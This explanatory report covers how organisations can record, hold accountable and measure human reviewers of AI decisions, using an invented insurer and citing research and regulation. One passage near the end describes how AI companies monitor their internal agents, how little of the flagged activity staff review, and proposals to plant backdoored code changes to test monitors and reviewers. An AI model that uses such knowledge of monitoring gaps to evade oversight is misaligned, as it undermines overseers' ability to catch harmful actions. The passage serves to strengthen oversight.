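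| Final decision and time | Pay, 10:12 | Who decided, and how long it took |
| Reason | The invoice date is 17 March, after the leak | Whether the evidence supports the decision |
| Reviewer's authority | Can pay or refuse claims up to $5,000 alone | Whether the reviewer was free to disagree |

Software can fill in everything except the two judgments and the reason. It should lock the first judgment before displaying the output, because a reviewer who can edit that judgment later may change it to match the final decision. A reviewer can open an invoice without reading it, so the log of opened files is more useful for proving that someone never opened the invoice.

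### A good and an empty justification

A good justification for paying the laptop claim would be, "The smudged digit in the invoice date matches the 7 in the shop's phone number, so the date is 17 March. The customer says the leak happened on 14 March, so the repair came after it."

An empty one would be: "All documents reviewed. The claim is consistent with the policy and the decision is appropriate."

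A reviewer could write the second reason without opening the file, and it would fit any claim the insurer has paid. The first reason can be checked, because a colleague who doubts it can look at the digit or phone the shop. An analyst can also search the records for other misread dates.

Pointing to evidence doesn't have to take long. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) asked crowd workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and to copy the passage that supported each judgment. Over 10,000 judgments, experienced workers took almost no extra time to do this, and their judgments were more reliable. An insurance claim is harder to judge than a web page, but the insurer could have its reviewers highlight the deciding passage and add one sentence.

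### How expecting to justify a decision changes it

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed decades of experiments on people who expected to justify their judgments to someone else. The effect of this expectation depended on what people knew about their audience and when they learned they would have to answer to it.

People who don't know what the audience thinks, and haven't yet made up their own minds, tend to consider objections in advance and think more self-critically. If they know the audience's opinion, they often just move towards it. If they have already decided, they mostly look for arguments in favour of the decision. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to improve thinking when people learn of it before forming an opinion and the audience:

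- has unknown views
- cares about accuracy
- cares about how people decide more than about any particular result
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask

The insurer could meet these conditions by telling reviewers from the start that a senior adjuster may ask about any claim. It would fail to meet them if it asked for reasons only after a customer complained, which would encourage reviewers to defend the decision, or if managers praised reviewers for agreeing with the system. In the second case, reviewers could tell from the AI output which answer their managers favoured, and making them more accountable could make them more likely to follow it.

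More effort doesn't always improve judgment. In experiments by Tetlock and Boettger (1989), people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details. A reviewer who feels obliged to write something substantial might mention the customer's untidy handwriting. Accountability also can't make up for missing knowledge, such as not knowing what a slow leak looks like.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

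A reviewer can be held accountable for how they reached a decision or for whether it was right. Lerner and Tetlock favoured accountability for how people decide, partly because people who expect to be judged on results may become defensive about their earlier choices. In one experiment they reviewed, by Simonson and Staw (1992), people put less money into a failing course of action when they expected to be judged on how they made their decisions.

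In a later and much longer experiment, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those held accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. The reasoning group, however, was better at sharing knowledge that helped others.

These forecasters eventually learned what had happened, but claims reviewers often don't. Even a careful reviewer will get some claims wrong because the evidence was misleading. It therefore makes sense for the insurer to judge a single decision by its process, and accuracy only over many claims with known answers. If it looked only at process, reviewers could learn to open every file and write tidy reasons without getting better at the job.

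### Accountability and automation bias

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether accountability makes people check a machine more carefully. Students flew a simulated plane with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for narrower goals, such as response time, didn't have the same benefit. So an insurer that asks reviewers to explain only their delays can't expect them to catch more errors.

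Professional pilots responded differently. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling some pilots that they would have to justify their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But these pilots differed from the others to begin with, so feeling accountable may not have caused the better checking.

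An experiment on AI advice in hiring also suggests that telling people they are responsible isn't enough. In *Check the Box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard, telling some that the system could make errors and others that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led to more checking, but the reminder of responsibility did not. The students in the flight simulator expected to have to explain themselves in a conversation, which is probably much harder to ignore than a sentence on a screen. For the insurer, ten-minute conversations about a few randomly chosen claims are likely to prompt more checking than a box labelled "I take responsibility for this decision."

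### What written reasons can't show

People can give sincere reasons that had nothing to do with their decision. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers sometimes swapped the photographs by sleight of hand before asking people to explain their choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

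A claims reviewer who follows the AI output could find a plausible reason afterwards and believe it was their real reason. Recording and locking the reviewer's first judgment before they see the output helps, because it shows what they thought beforehand, but it can't show whether the reason they later give was the real one.

Copied reasons are a simpler problem. Wang, Khanna and Najafi (2017) analysed 23,630 hospital progress notes and found that clinicians had typed 18% of the text in a typical note and copied 46%, while the software had imported the rest. Copying can be reasonable, since the same reason may apply to twenty claims for the same kind of leak. The insurer could search for identical reasons and check whether each file contains the facts cited.

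If an AI system drafts the reason, the text will look specific even when the reviewer has read nothing. The draft may also influence the decision. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant shifted what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. It is safer to use AI only to correct the spelling and grammar of a reason the reviewer has already written.

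### Reasons required only for overrides

Many organisations ask reviewers for a reason only when they override the system. As Sterz and colleagues warned, this makes agreement the quicker choice, although it seems efficient to record reasons only where the reviewer and the system differ.

A trial in US primary care shows how strongly requiring reasons for only one choice can affect decisions. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) asked some clinicians to type a justification whenever they prescribed antibiotics for a respiratory infection that didn't call for them. The justification, or a note that there was none, went into the patient's record. Unnecessary prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits, compared with a fall from 24.1% to 13.1% among clinicians who received none of the trial's interventions. The researchers wanted to discourage those prescriptions, but an insurer that requires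 reasons only for overrides discourages decisions it hired reviewers to make.

Requiring reasons for acceptances as well as overrides costs little. Reviewers who meet the insurer's pass marks override about 290 low-band recommendations a week and accept 710. Spending one minute on a reason for each acceptance would take 12 hours a week and cost about $850. Requiring reasons only for overrides would save that money, but if it led reviewers to let five more errors stand each week, at $200 each, those errors would cost $1,000.

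One minute on each of the 1,000 claims takes nearly 17 hours, and the insurer's six reviewers have only 13 to spare. The insurer should reduce unnecessary referrals first, or ask for full reasons on a random share of claims. If it samples claims, the software should pick them without regard to whether the reviewer agreed with the system, and reviewers should know in advance that any claim could be chosen.

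### How long the law requires records to last

Colorado's new law requires deployers and developers to keep the records they need to demonstrate compliance. Deployers must keep them for at least three years after a decision, and developers for at least three years after creating them. The law's examples mostly concern software, such as version numbers and change logs, and don't mention reviewers' reasons. But without a record of the review, a deployer would struggle to show, when it has to, that its reviewer considered primary evidence and didn't default to the output.

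In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the draft rules, graduate student Kerry Thornhill asked that such records cover what reviewers actually considered. Thornhill argued that people can't use a right to review unless they can identify the grounds for the decision. According to PYMNTS, the adopted rules specify when companies may turn down a request, so companies also need to record their reasons for doing so.

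The invented insurer might be exempt in its insurance business, because the new law treats insurers as compliant there if they are subject to Colorado's separate statute on their use of outside consumer data and algorithms. If so, a customer would have no right under the new law to a review of a refused laptop claim, but the insurer's own job applicants would still be covered.

California's privacy regulations create a different need for records. According to Zweifel-Keegan, people can ask what output a covered system produced about them and how the business used it. A lender that deletes the output after a loan officer decides could not answer that request.

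The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also identify the people who verified a match. But the logs generally cover what the system did and needn't contain a reviewer's reasons. Six months may be too short for someone who finds out about an error a year later. The insurer could keep the decision, the reason and the supporting evidence for as long as a customer can sue, and delete detailed data on reviewers' clicks much sooner.

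### Colorado's presumption that the output mattered

Colorado's duties apply only if an AI output "materially influenced" a decision. The rules adopted in November 2026 make it hard for a company to avoid those duties by saying that a human decided. Staney reports that the rules presume influence if the system produced something like a score, ranking or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision. Evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information or decided against the output can help rebut the presumption.

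In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

A judgment recorded before the output appears could help, but it may not be decisive. Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of the test in August. One listed a prior independent judgment as evidence that the output did not influence the decision. The other covered independent review, expertise and authority. The adopted rules, as Staney describes them, are closer to the second version, and Staney's list of accepted evidence doesn't include a prior judgment.

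A locked entry made at 10:09 is good evidence that the reviewer had analysed the file independently. If the final decision matches that entry, the company can argue that the system's output did not change the decision. But the same record is evidence that the output influenced the reviewer if they switched to the system's answer at 10:12. A company that relies on these records has to accept that some of them will count against it.

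Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* observed that the August wording of the presumption fitted most tools that screen applicants, rank résumés or score interviews. Crenshaw asked the state to narrow the presumption to the standard in the law. The law requires that an output affect the outcome, but it also expressly allows the Attorney General to adopt presumptions. Putting the burden on the company is reasonable because the company holds the records, while a rejected applicant can't know what the manager read.

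### Cigna's time records

Time records can become evidence against a company, as in the dispute over the US health insurer Cigna. In 2023, ProPublica used the company's internal records to report that Cigna doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each rejected claim. At that speed, 300,000 rejections take 100 hours, compared with 50,000 hours at the invented insurer's ten minutes each.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, arguing that software had in effect made decisions that their health plans left to doctors. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims but allowed others to proceed, including one that Cigna's process conflicted with the plans' wording. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't settle how the doctors had worked.

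Cigna replied that the software is a simple tool that doesn't use AI, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care. Patients may still have to pay the bill.

Average review time can be misleading if doctors approve claims in batches. A doctor might spend an hour deciding that a test is never justified for a certain diagnosis, then apply that conclusion to thousands of claims in seconds. That could be a sensible way to apply a fixed rule, but it isn't a review of each patient's circumstances. Long review times are weaker evidence than short ones, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

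### The moral crumple zone

Records can also be used unfairly against the reviewer, whose name is on the decision. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame for a failure can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over the automated system. The operator's taking the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

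One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators thought a valve had closed because an indicator light had gone out. The light going out meant only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, which was stuck open. Many accounts attributed the accident to operator error, though the information in the control room was misleading.

The idea still allows that operators can be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against complacency. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver could have watched the road, but Uber had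 designed a job in which people were likely to lose attention.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase "human in the loop" makes the arrangements it describes sound safer than they are. They point out that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim a human role without explaining it. They don't measure how often companies do this, but they suggest useful questions about any such claim, including what the person can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect.

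### When penalties weaken oversight

An organisation might try to make reviewers more careful by punishing mistakes. This can backfire if a wrong override costs the reviewer more than a wrong agreement. Let D be the reviewer's penalty for a wrong override and A the penalty for wrongly agreeing. A reviewer who wants to avoid penalties will override only when

probability that the system is wrong > D ÷ (D + A)

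A reviewer who faces equal penalties for wrong overrides and wrong acceptances will override a recommendation when it is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If the penalty for a wrong override is three times as large, the threshold rises to 75%, so the reviewer will accept a recommendation that is 60% likely to be wrong. On a claim where an error costs the insurer $200, accepting that recommendation has an expected cost of $120, compared with $80 for overriding it.

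Courts may create the same imbalance. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to act as jurors in a case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56% when no AI was used, 73% when an AI had detected the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, and 50% when the AI had missed it too. These were short written cases, and real jurors hear much more evidence. But a radiologist who knows of such results has a reason to follow the AI even when it seems wrong.

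Penalties on companies have different effects. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models firms that sell human oversight of AI. Clients can't easily see whether a firm's reviewers can still catch errors, so a firm can prove its quality by promising to pay if they fail. The payment has to exceed the client's loss because the client can't always prove a failure. If a failure costs $1,000 and the client can prove it 60% of the time, the payment must be about $1,670 to cover the loss on average.

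Some courts won't enforce a contractual payment larger than the loss unless it protects a legitimate interest. Bauer argues that courts may not recognise keeping skilled reviewers as such an interest until they see a market for it, and that the market may not develop until courts enforce the payments. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has ruled on this question. Bauer's model uses inputs chosen from legal sources, not estimated from data. It covers contracts between companies, so it doesn't support fining individual reviewers.

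The insurer can avoid the problem with its own staff by treating both kinds of error equally and disciplining them only for dishonesty or repeated carelessness. Reviewers who promptly report their own mistakes shouldn't be penalized for it, because a mistake reported the same day is usually still easy to correct.

### Dividing responsibility

Responsibility should follow control:

| Who | What they control | What they should answer for |
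|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | What they read, decide and write | Ignoring evidence they had time to read, or giving a false reason |
| Manager | Workload, training and the response to overrides | Targets that make careful review impossible |
| Deployer | Whether to use the system, its threshold, the rules and the review screen | A process that predictably lets errors through |
| Developer | The model, its documentation and its updates | Known faults or important changes that it didn't disclose |

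Suppose the insurer wrongly refuses the laptop claim even after a review. If the record shows that the reviewer had ten minutes and never opened the invoice, the reviewer bears much of the responsibility. If every reviewer that week spent two minutes on each claim because of a new target, the manager does. If the screen displayed only an AI summary with the wrong date, whoever at the insurer approved that design is at fault. And if the developer knew that its latest version misread smudged digits but didn't warn its customers, it should share the blame. Several of these can be true at once, so finding a careless reviewer shouldn't end the investigation.

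Colorado's law takes a similar approach when someone sues over discrimination by an AI-influenced decision. Courts must divide responsibility between the deployer and the developer according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. With some exceptions, neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. The law doesn't divide responsibility within a company, so the insurer has to do that itself, preferably before anything goes wrong. It should name a senior manager who can change the threshold or switch the system off, and who has to explain the results if they do neither.

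## Measuring whether the review catches errors

A manager responsible for a review process needs to know how many errors it catches. The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers replace, is a poor guide to this, although it is the easiest figure to calculate from the records.

### Why override rates mislead

When the insurer's reviewers see the system's output, they make 180 correct and 35 wrong overrides on 1,000 low-band claims, a rate of 21.5%. A manager might take that as a sign of healthy independence. But the rate doesn't reveal that the reviewers also accepted 120 wrong recommendations, and reviewers of very different ability could have the same rate:

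| Reviewers | Errors caught, of 300 | Right outputs overturned, of 700 | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's | 180 | 35 | 21.5% | 155 |
| Override at random | 65 | 150 | 21.5% | 385 |
| Override only when certain, and are always right | 215 | 0 | 21.5% | 85 |

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recommends comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. This helps a little because it can reveal a minimum number of missed errors. If 300 recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 215, they must have missed at least 85. Ghanem also points out that someone who never overrides a system known to make errors isn't reviewing it. But an override rate that matches the error rate wouldn't prove that reviewers catch errors, because a reviewer who overrides at random could reach the same rate.

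The rate at which a reviewer's decisions differ from an algorithm's recommendations can change without a significant change in accuracy. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in a Wisconsin court in which the judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendation in a random subset of cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when it was hidden and 24.5% when it was shown, but the judge's error rate didn't change significantly.

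### The two rates that matter

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, which is 180 of 300, or 60%. The false-overturn rate is the share of right outputs that they replace with wrong ones, which is 35 of 700, or 5%. Both require someone to establish the right answers independently, so they take more work to measure than an override rate.

A catch rate alone can make reviewers look better than they are. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces that commercial face-recognition software had matched. The volunteers rejected between 79% and 91% of the false matches, depending on the software's security setting, but they failed to confirm a third of the genuine matches. Nine of the twelve pairs each person saw were false matches, which may have made the volunteers suspicious.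 At a border crossing where nearly every match is genuine, reviewers with these error rates would cause far more errors than they prevented.

### Separating skill from suspicion

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them or just by rejecting more outputs. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer overrides everything beyond some cut-off. Skill, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off:

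d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-overturn rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-overturn rate)]

Here z(share) is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the insurer's reviewers, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(5%) is −1.65, so d′ is 1.9 and c is 0.70. A positive c means reviewers tend to accept outputs, and a negative c means they tend to reject them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to AI models that check other models' work, points out that a single accuracy score can't distinguish a change in skill from a change in suspicion.

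| Reviewers | Errors caught | Right outputs overturned | d′ | c | Errors left per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the output | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.70 | 155 |
| Same skill, more suspicious | 85% | 20% | 1.9 | −0.10 | 185 |
| Same skill, best cut-off | 69% | 8% | 1.9 | 0.45 | 149 |
| Decide independently | 85% | 5% | 2.7 | 0.30 | 80 |

If a manager told the reviewers to be more suspicious, they might catch 75 more errors but overturn 105 more right outputs. The best cut-off depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. By the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a reviewer should override when the evidence is more likely to come from a wrong output than from a right one by at least this factor:

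(share of outputs right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a wrong override ÷ cost of a missed error)

If both kinds of error are equally serious, the factor for the low band is 700 ÷ 300, or 2.3. Moving to the best cut-off would remove only 6 errors a week, while raising reviewers' skill to the level they show when they decide independently would remove 75. The insurer should therefore change the screen rather than tell staff to be more vigilant.

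Small samples can produce rates of 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so a reviewer who overturns none of 20 correct outputs gets a rate of 0.5 ÷ 21, or 2.4%.

The measure also has a deeper weakness. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, told 31 airport security officers to be readier to reject bags, and their d′ fell, although a valid measure of skill should have stayed the same. A likely reason is that some prohibited items are much harder to see than others, which spreads out the impressions they give. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a variant that allows for this, with s set to 0.5:

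dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false-overturn rate)]

The choice between d′ and dₐ as the skill score can reverse a ranking. One job candidate catches 95% of errors but overturns 20% of right outputs, while the other catches 85% and overturns 5%. The first candidate scores slightly lower on d′ (2.5 against 2.7) but slightly higher on dₐ (2.6 against 2.4). The insurer should report both rates next to any skill score and ignore small differences in the score.

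### Building and placing seeded cases

Where errors are common, senior adjusters can estimate the catch rate by rechecking recommendations that reviewers accepted. About 15% of the low-band recommendations reviewers accept are wrong, so 100 rechecks would find about 15 missed errors. Where errors are rare, rechecking finds almost none, so the organisation has to supply errors itself through seeded cases, which have known right answers and are placed among real cases.

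The insurer can start with a past claim like those in its qualification test, then alter the AI output and leave the evidence unchanged. For example, the output could give the invoice date as 11 March when the invoice clearly shows 17 March. A list of error types helps the insurer avoid testing the same mistake repeatedly. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) listed 62 types of error in psychology papers and planted 100 errors in ten of them. The first set was so basic that AI models caught it immediately. Making harder errors meant deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, and an insurer could also have the output omit a relevant policy exclusion.

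Somebody should then check that each error is real and matters. In *Tampered ML* (2026), people compared an original experiment design with an altered one and chose the sounder. They learned what the flaw was only after choosing, and then judged whether it was valid, ambiguous or invalid. The insurer also needs seeded claims with correct outputs, because it can't use planted errors alone to measure how often reviewers overturn outputs that were right.

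Errors the system has made are better for testing reviewers than invented ones. Ghanem proposes dividing reviewers' miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on errors seeded independently of it. If reviewers miss 40% of the system's errors but only 20% of the invented ones, the ratio is 2. The same things probably fool both the reviewers and the system, and a test with only invented errors would show half the reviewers' miss rate on the system's errors.

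Adding 20 seeded claims a week, half of them with wrong outputs, would increase the workload by 2% and provide 100 seeded errors in ten weeks. A much larger share would distort the result, since people catch more errors when errors are common. Seeded claims should arrive at the usual times and in the usual format, with current dates and believable customer details, and no reviewer should get the same one twice. The software also has to keep them out of the payment run.

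Reviewers should know that seeded cases exist and what the insurer does with the results, but not which claims are seeded. Showing them the answer soon after each test helps them learn from it. ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit toolkit, suggests a harsher "mystery shopping" test, in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. This could show whether reviewers stand by a correct override, but it would damage trust if they hadn't been warned about such tests.

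If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% interval for their true catch rate is about 50% to 70%:

60% ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) = 60% ± 9.6 points

Quadrupling the number of seeded errors halves the margin of error. For a single reviewer who catches 6 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from roughly 31% to 83%, which is far too wide to justify disciplining or rewarding anyone.

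### What airports have learned

Airports have used seeded cases for years under the name threat image projection. The software inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags, and records whether the security officer notices them. Many countries require it. Under EU rules, officers at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again if their catch rate falls below a minimum.

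In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where officers caught 88% of the inserted items. They asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images, and 34% were rated unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through a shoe or float at an odd angle. Others were in places no attacker would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a packed bag.

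Unrealistic images are generally easier to spot, so officers would probably catch fewer than 88% of real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the figure useful for comparing officers, because those who do better on inserted images also do better on a certification test. The insurer should likewise trust seeded cases more for comparisons between months or error types than for the absolute catch rate. It can make the seeded cases more convincing by choosing claims with many documents, where an altered detail doesn't stand out.

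### Seeded errors in AI outputs

Seeded tests of people who review AI outputs are still rare. The closest large example is Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent, in which only 13.6% of paid testers rejected a planted dangerous command.

AI companies also employ staff to investigate suspicious behaviour that automated monitors flag in internal AI agents. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, found that outside testers had planted failures to test the monitors, but that nobody had published a comparable test of the staff who investigate the flags. At Anthropic, those staff read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts flagged each week. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all of the agents' activity and reporting the share that neither the monitors nor the staff catch. They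 cite as precedents airport screening and US clinical laboratories, which must test samples whose correct results are known only to the assessors. They caution that such tests probably overstate real detection, since reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

For the insurer, their measure gives a much worse result than the catch rate. Reviewers who see the output correct 60% of the errors in their queue, but those 180 corrections are only 32% of the system's 570 weekly errors. Most of the uncorrected errors are in claims that no reviewer sees.

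### Checking cases that nobody referred

To find errors the system made with high confidence, the insurer has to check a random sample of the claims that the system decided alone. If it checks 300 and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%, because at a 1% error rate the chance of drawing 300 correct claims is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of n claims contains no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. The actual error rate in the insurer's high band is 1%, so a sample of 300 would contain about three errors on average.

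The people doing the checking need to be more accurate than the decisions they check. In a sample of 300 claims with three errors, a reviewer who is right 92% of the time would wrongly dispute about 24 of the 297 correct claims, making the real errors hard to pick out. Having a senior adjuster check all 300 would cost $45,000. Having ordinary reviewers check them first would cost $3,600, and sending the 27 or so disputed claims to a senior adjuster would add about $4,000. But the first check will miss some errors. If it catches only 60% of them, finding none in 300 claims shows only that the true error rate is below about 1.7%.

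Recording when each error was found also helps. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends tracking, for randomly selected AI outputs, what kind of review each had, how severe any defects were, and whether they were found during review, after it, or only once the output was in use. At the insurer, an error found on appeal after a reviewer approved the refusal counts as a miss.

### Comparing the process with the AI or the reviewer alone

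Reviewers can catch many errors and still be part of a badly designed process, so the insurer should compare complete ways of working:

| Process | Errors a week | Weekly cost, $200 an error |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 570 | $114,000 |
| Reviewers alone | 800 | $280,000 |
| AI, with reviewers who see its output on low-band claims | 425 | $97,000 |
| AI, with reviewers who decide low-band claims independently | 350 | $82,000 |

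*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It describes increasingly demanding standards for doing this, from taking over when a system fails, to detecting its errors, to synergy, where people and AI together do better than either alone. On the low band, reviewers who see the output meet the middle standard because they cut errors from 300 to 155. They don't meet the highest because they would leave only 80 errors if they worked without seeing the output.

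Those figures come from an invented example, and a real organisation would have to measure its own. Its ordinary records won't be enough, because its decisions determine which outcomes it sees. A court, for example, never learns whether someone it detained would have offended if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues proved that randomly showing or hiding the algorithm's recommendation still makes it possible to measure the difference in error rates between the two conditions, even when nobody can calculate either rate. In the Wisconsin trial, the algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw its recommendation, mainly because it recommended cash bail too often.

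In such a comparison, the claims that show the recommendation must be chosen at random, and the software must store the recommendation even when it is hidden. The customer must not know which kind of review the claim got, so that the recommendation can affect the outcome only through the reviewer's decision. Whoever determines the correct answers shouldn't know either.

Reviewers' judgement also changes as they get used to a system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials addressed this. Randomising claim by claim, the simplest design, can give a biased result, because a reviewer who has come to rely on the output may judge less carefully when it is hidden. The paper proposes randomising reviewers instead, so that some always see the output, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered times.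 This separates the effect of first seeing the output from the effect of getting used to it.

A hospital group with 60 radiologists could run that design, but in a team of six, differences between individuals would probably obscure the result. The insurer can randomise by claim and repeat the test a few months later to see whether the gap has changed.

### Acting on the results

The referral rule uses reviewers' measured accuracy in place of the assumed 92%. Reviewers who see the output are right on 84.5% of low-band claims, and a review has to add 6 points to be worthwhile, so the referral threshold falls from 86% to 78.5%. Random checks correct the rule's estimate of the system's accuracy. If they showed that the system was right on only 75% of middle-band claims about water damage, those claims should go to reviewers.

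Breaking the results down by type of error shows where reviewers need training. Suppose the 100 seeded errors included 40 misread dates, 30 duplicate invoices and 30 forged invoices, and reviewers caught 34, 20 and 6 of them. The gap between 85% for dates and 20% for forgeries is too large to be due to chance. A session on forgeries, or a specialist to handle suspicious invoices, could prevent many misses, whereas most of the time in a general refresher course would be wasted.

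To decide on staffing, the insurer can compare catch rates on busy and quiet days. Reviewers have no reason to doubt a plausible wrong number until they open the source, which takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers a hint of how much that time matters, though its reviewer was an AI model. The model checked drafts that each had one wrong financial figure. It caught none of the errors without lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

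Speed needs its own measure when an AI agent keeps working during the review. Pistillo and colleagues add up the time from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to fix. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, a delay that hiring more reviewers wouldn't have shortened much.

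The insurer should measure again whenever it changes the system or its settings, because a better system can make errors that are harder to catch. In the face-recognition study, the software's strictest setting produced the fewest false matches, but reviewers' d′ on those matches was 1.24, compared with 1.81 at the loosest setting. The share of false matches that reviewers missed also varied almost twofold among four products of similar accuracy. A buyer choosing between such products should test how well its own staff catch each one's errors.

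### Checklists and tests

Many organisations will be tempted to use a checklist instead of a test to prove that their oversight works. One sample item from Langer and colleagues is whether the system has a stop button. In May 2026 the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) issued a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the checklist is addressed to EU institutions but is also useful to companies, and that it covers documented governance and training, among other things. The EDPS stresses that the effectiveness of oversight depends on how an organisation designs it and carries it out in practice.

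The insurer could satisfy every item on such a list even if its reviewers missed 120 of 300 errors. Langer and colleagues also worry that, without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. But tests have limits beyond their cost. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so a seeded case about fairness may have no agreed right answer. A catch rate also doesn't show whether a reviewer reports to the team that built the system.

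Ghanem's framework for software security combines both kinds of evidence in a table of conditions and indicators:

| Condition | What it requires | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Reviewers can do the task unaided and practise regularly | Unaided catch rate on seeded faults |
| Time | Reviewers have longer than a competent person needs | Median review time against the time available, and queue length |
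| Information | Reviewers see the evidence, its origin, the system's uncertainty and the limits on its actions | Missing fields in decision records |
| Judgment before verdict | Reviewers record a view before seeing the output | Share of decisions with a prior view, and the disagreement rate |
| Vigilance | Reviewers meet seeded faults and varying reliability | Catch rate over time, and override rate against the system's error rate |
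| Independence | Reviewers are separate from the team that builds or runs the system | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest |
| Authority to halt | Someone can stop the system before serious harm | Time to halt in drills |

The indicators for competence, vigilance and halting measure what people can do. The others mostly come from records, and a team could score well on them while catching few errors. The table also has no row for false overturns, so it wouldn't show if a reviewer had achieved a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything. Ghanem's paper is conceptual and sets no pass marks. Ghanem predicts that checking a sample of an AI's actions within fixed limits will catch more errors than requiring human approval for every action when volumes are high, but nobody has tested this directly. The insurer could add the missing row and start with the pass marks from its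 qualification test, which are 85% of errors caught and at most 5% of correct outputs overturned.
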